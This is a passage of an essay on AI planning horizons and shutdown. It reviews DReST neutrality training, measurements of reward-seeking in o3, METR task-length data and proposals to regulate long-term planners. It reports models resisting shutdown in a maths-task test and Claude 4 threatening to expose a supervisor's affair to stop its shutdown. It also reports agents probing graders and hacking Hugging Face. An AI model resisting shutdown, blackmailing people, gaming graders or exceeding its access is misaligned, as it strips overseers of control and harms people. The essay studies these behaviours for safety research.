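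With DReST, the four models' neutrality scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that chose by coin toss would score only about 0.90 on this test, because the researchers estimate each split from eight answers. Usefulness was at least 0.99 in every case.

The researchers then gave the models choices that had not appeared in training, like the legal brief. The table shows how often each model chose to spend effort on running longer.

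| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made every model less likely to influence its shutdown, but on the main test all four still chose to do so about two thirds of the time or more. A fully neutral agent would never do so, however large the gain. The models did so less often when the gain was small, which suggests that training weakened their preference for longer runs without removing it. The researchers added the small-gain test after noticing that the effect was largest when gains were small.

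General randomness doesn't seem to explain the change. The DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 95 percent of the time when doing so would improve the score at some run length and worsen it at none. They did so at most 8 percent of the time when it would lower the expected score. Two models also fell below 50 percent on the small-gain test, whereas making every choice more random could only have moved them towards 50 percent, not below it.

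These results all come from answers to short hypothetical questions. Cullen and colleagues plan to test language models that carry out tasks on computers, where a model would have to act to influence shutdown rather than pick that option from a list.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score hides a large loss of performance. On one of the grids, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent always presses it, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because it does as well as possible for whichever run length it chooses.

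Suppose the short run allows 1 coin and the long run 100. The ordinary agent gets 100 coins and the neutral one averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the long run could offer any number of coins. But an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths never loses more than half of the best possible total. If it chose evenly among ten lengths, and only one allowed enough time for the job, it could lose nine tenths.

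Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because an agent that maximised its total score would have to prefer the longer run, and agents with that preference are liable to resist shutdown. They cite an argument by Thornley that neutral agents can be useful in the everyday sense, and plan to test it. They suggest that companies train agents on tasks where the outcome of each action is certain, and rely on the agents being neutral rather than random in the uncertain conditions of real use.

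Thorstad's objection probably matters less when the operators decide how long the agent runs, because they can give it five steps and it will collect all the coins. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent is supposed to manage its own running time. For example, a strictly neutral robot would have no reason to stop work to recharge if the only benefit were a longer run. One option in the small-gain test was to request extra computing priority, which many users would want an agent to do if it improved the expected result.

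A neutral agent might also build a successor that isn't neutral. Replying to a reader of the update, one of the researchers agreed that POST alone doesn't rule this out. The researcher added that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice what a neutral agent was building, because it wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide the work in order to avoid an earlier shutdown.

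### Does training teach models to seek reward?

The effect of a short horizon in training depends on what models learn to want from it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for signs that a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents saying that its grader rewards a certain coding style and its developer prefers the opposite style.
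2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that say the reverse.
3. Measure how often each copy uses the first style, and subtract the second copy's rate from the first's.

If one copy uses the style 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Reversing the beliefs matters because frequent mentions in the documents could be enough to make a single copy adopt a style.

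The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

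The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers already knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second, weaker reward hacker changed far less.

The growth over training may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning isn't always enough to produce the effect.

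One possible explanation is how varied the training was. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in a toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

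A calculation cruder than either model illustrates the idea. Suppose every training example strengthens each strategy that works on it by 1 percent. A habit specific to one task grows only when that task comes up, while seeking reward grows every time. Suppose also that seeking reward starts out a million times weaker than each habit and that training uses 2,000 examples. If the examples are split equally between two tasks, each habit is still about 50 times stronger than seeking reward at the end. If they are split equally among ten tasks, seeking reward ends up about 60 times stronger than each habit.

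### Reward now or reward later?

These results don't show how far into the future a model's reward-seeking extends, because Højmark and colleagues' documents varied what the grader rewards but not when the reward would arrive. Varied training tasks don't show this either, because a model that seeks reward only in the current episode and one that also seeks it later could earn the same scores on all of them.

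The same method could test this more directly. Researchers could teach two copies of a model that a certain coding style lowers their score in the current episode. They would also teach the first copy that the style raises scores in later episodes, and the second that it has no effect on them. A model that optimises only for reward within the episode should avoid the style in both cases. If the first copy used the style more often than the second, it would be giving up reward now for reward in later episodes, even though its training never reinforced actions for their effects on later episodes.

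## Deployed agents: the value of long tasks and the risks within short ones

How much a developer loses by giving an agent a short horizon depends on how much valuable work needs a long one. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers against adopting MONA, partly because it can reduce performance. At that time, the best AI agents could complete software tasks that take people about an hour. By November 2026, the leading models could complete software tasks that take people about a working week.

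### How METR measures task length

Both figures are METR's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three main steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead.
2. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
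3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50 or 80 percent.

GPT-5 had a task horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it had a 50 percent chance of success overall, but its chances varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only ones where trying again would have helped.

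Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so they run for much less time than these figures might suggest. METR doesn't count a long list of short jobs as a long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could easily share them out.

METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May it warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, but the human times for those tasks are also estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

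METR (2026) says that even for shorter tasks, the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The rate of growth is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the estimated doubling time.

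Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. People still chose the priorities and often had to step in. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least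 one intervention.

The results on this kind of work are much weaker than METR's. OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

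Agents can handle only much shorter tasks when more reliability is required. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates METR's chart to September 2026 and gets 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability, while OpenAI's internal data support only about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability and some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. But there is good reason to expect a gap, since METR's tasks are self-contained and real ones often depend on knowledge of earlier work.

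In an outside test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### What would a limit cost?

Suppose a rule kept agents to tasks below a certain length. If METR's time horizon for the leading models is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, we can express the loss from the rule in months of progress.

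| Longest task allowed, in human working time | Doublings given up | Months of progress given up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.3 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 3.3 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 5.3 | 19 |
| 15 minutes | 7.3 | 26 |

A four-hour limit would set users back about a year, or two years by the end of 2027 if the trend continues. But OpenAI's data suggest that users would lose much less today. Its agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, so a four-hour limit would mostly exclude work that the agents can't yet finish without help. A user who needs 80 percent reliability might lose very little even with a one-hour limit.

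Users could also divide long jobs into short ones. Suppose a manager splits a 40-hour job into ten pieces, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each piece. The agent completes all ten at the first attempt only 35 percent of the time. If the manager checks every piece and orders another attempt after each failure, the ten pieces take about 11 attempts in total, on average. This works only if each new attempt has an independent chance of success, and GPT-5's results suggest that an agent will fail at some pieces every time. The manager must also be able to tell good unfinished work from bad, and MONA's overseer faces the same difficulty.

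The length of a job doesn't determine how far ahead an agent must care about reward. An agent rewarded only at the end of a 3,000-action job needs a γ of about 0.99977 per action for that reward to have half its full weight at the start. If an agent with that γ earned one unit of reward per action just by running, it would give up about 4,300 units to avoid shutdown at the next action. But if an overseer scores every action well enough, an agent with γ = 0 can do the same job, and METR would record the same task horizon for both agents.

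Where people can supply good intermediate scores, limiting the agent's own planning would therefore sacrifice less than one would infer from the table. OpenAI's researchers already intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeed, so they provide some of this supervision now. Supervision will become more of a burden as agents need less help for other reasons.

### When looking less far ahead works better

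A shorter horizon can improve performance if the agent's model of the world is inaccurate. Suppose an agent can take 10 units of reward now or begin a plan that, according to its model, will yield 20 units after 50 steps. The model has a 98 percent chance of being right about each step, and any mistake ruins the plan, so the plan yields only 7.3 units on average. An agent that trusts its model and doesn't discount will choose the plan anyway, while one with γ = 0.98 values the plan at 7.3 units and takes the 10.

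In 2015 Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis proved a more general result. Their agent learns a model from n samples of what each action does in each state. It plans with a discount factor γ, but its designer judges the outcome with a higher one, γₑ. With high probability, the agent's loss compared with perfect planning is at most the sum of two terms:

- The first is R × (γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. This is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ.
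- The second is proportional to R/((1 − γ)²√n). This is the cost of errors in the model, and it grows as γ rises because small errors add up over a long plan.

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second term by at least 100. The agent would need at least 10,000 times as many samples to cancel that increase. The bound describes the worst case, so actual losses may be much smaller.

The second term also depends on how many different policies could turn out to be best. A higher γ increases that number, and with it the chance that a policy looks good only because of errors in the model, which statisticians call overfitting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that Jiang and colleagues left open how quickly the number of such policies grows as γ rises, and finds that it seems to grow gradually. A designer can therefore adjust γ to suit the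 quality of the model. Experiments show that an intermediate γ works best and that the best value rises as the agent gets more data.

Later work supports this pattern. *POMRL* (2022) finds that accurate prior knowledge lengthens the best planning horizon, just as more data does. Ron Amit, Ron Meir and Kamil Ciosek showed in 2020 that, for some learning algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a standard penalty against overfitting.

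Some problems need little foresight. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes a planning horizon beyond which more information about the future no longer increases profit, even when the forecasts are perfect. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) counts the steps of lookahead an agent needs to act optimally. The number of action sequences to search grows quickly with each step. With four actions available at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and about a million of ten. But in 82 percent of the problems the paper studied, the agent could look less far ahead if it used a rough estimate of what came afterwards.

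Shortening the horizon is less helpful when the agent could learn more about its environment. In the diagnosis and gambling tasks of *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, even γ = 0.95 was too low for valuing information to help. An impatient agent may never make the observations that would justify a longer plan.

The main limitation for safety is that this advantage shrinks as agents improve. If the model in the first example were right about each step 99 percent of the time, the plan would yield 12.1 units on average, and the agent with γ = 0.98 would lose about 2 units by turning it down. A short horizon reduces performance most in capable agents with accurate models, which also have the most to gain from seeking power.

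### Resisting shutdown in the middle of a short task

Even an agent with a short task may have a reason to avoid shutdown before it finishes. Thorstad describes a 2026 test of this by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

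The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

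Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already re-examined an earlier version of these results in 2025. When they clarified the strengthened instruction by telling three leading models to shut down by continuing to run the command for the next problem, none resisted any more. In another version, they told the models that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable model, and again none resisted.

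A model that was protecting its own future should have resisted more in the second version, after learning that shutdown would be permanent. The simplest explanation for the original behaviour is that the models had two conflicting instructions and gave priority to the maths problems. A model could also have recognised the test and hidden its preferences, but the results Thorstad describes show no sign of this.

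Thorstad urges caution about Schlatter and colleagues' findings because they come from a single task in which resisting did no serious harm, and because most of the resistance that remained after instructions were added came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study. But an operator trying to stop an ordinary agent would still have a problem if it kept working whenever its instructions were slightly ambiguous.

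An agent can behave this way even with a short planning horizon. Suppose five problems remain and the agent earns 1 unit for each one it solves. Even with γ = 0.5 per problem, the remaining reward is worth 0.97 units, almost as much as solving a problem immediately. If disabling the script takes only a few commands, even a very impatient agent will find it worthwhile. An end date after the last problem wouldn't remove this incentive, since all the reward comes before it.

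This test's original design can't distinguish an agent that wants to finish its task from one that wants to keep running for later purposes. To learn about horizons, researchers could vary the number of problems remaining and the work needed to disable the script. The first agent should resist less when little of the task is left, while the second should resist even on the last problem.

In another test, which gave the model more reason to plan, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) let Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This plan needed only a few hours of foresight, so a model with a planning horizon of one working day could still have made it.

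### Harm for the sake of an immediate score

Agents can also cause harm when no one is threatening to shut them down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

An agent with a very short horizon can still cause harm in pursuit of a higher score, because a score at the end of an evaluation arrives within the episode. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.6 from honest work and 0.9 if it first spends ten steps finding out how its grader works. With γ = 0.99 per step, the 0.9 is worth about 0.81 after discounting for the ten-step delay, so the agent prefers to investigate the grader. It would prefer honest work only if γ were below about 0.96, which would also discourage it from spending ten steps on useful preparation with the same benefit.

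One-step training could remove the incentive to investigate the grader, but only if the overseer didn't approve of the individual steps. A rule against unauthorised access would address the harm more directly, because it would apply no matter how soon the agent benefited.

Limits on running time are also an imprecise way to limit how much agents do. Agents often work several times faster than people, so an eight-hour run may contain several days' worth of human work, and one user can start many agents at once. A limit in hours would allow more activity whenever developers made agents faster, even if no agent's interest in the future had changed.

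### Should governments restrict long-term planners?

Michael Cohen, who helped design the agent in the sealed room, wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They propose restricting capable agents that plan over long periods. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They are most concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises future reward has an incentive to take control of how people provide that reward.

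Cohen and colleagues argue for a restriction because testing cannot reliably and safely establish that a highly capable agent is safe. An agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, so a good result is weak evidence of safety. If testers give the agent a realistic opportunity to escape human control, it may succeed, and they may learn that it is unsafe too late to stop it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building such agents once they are capable enough to be dangerous, and should control the resources needed to build them. Less capable planners could remain legal.

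One objection is that regulators can't easily tell which agents plan for the long term. They could inspect the discount factor and episode length used in training, but a system trained on short episodes may still acquire longer-term goals. A developer could also give a one-step agent scores that include the value of later results, as in the Bellman example, which would make it act like a patient agent. The definition in *Science* probably covers this case, because it concerns what the whole algorithm does, but an inspector who looked only at the discount factor would miss it.

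The restriction could also rule out valuable work, since much of the demand for agents comes from people who want to delegate longer jobs. A company or country that ignored the rule could gain an advantage. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance more than the evidence behind them justifies, and the same criticism would apply more strongly to a ban. Cohen and colleagues' best reply is that the ban would cover only agents too dangerous to test. The amount of valuable work lost would then depend on how governments defined that category, which nobody can yet do very precisely.

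Developers might also move their work to systems just outside the rule. OpenAI saw something similar after it restricted its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. Computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. Such a shift would be good if the other systems were safer, but would achieve much less if they were equally patient and only slightly less capable.

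No frontier-AI law adopted in 2025 or 2026 seems to use planning horizon as a criterion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, identify the most advanced models mainly by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts a model's evasion of its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that large developers must address, but it applies the same test to patient and myopic systems.

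The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for sources of risk, but it sets no limit on how far ahead a model may plan.

The California law probably uses a computing threshold because computing power is much easier to verify than how much an agent values the future. As a result, the law would cover a strictly myopic agent trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations but not a very patient one trained with slightly less.
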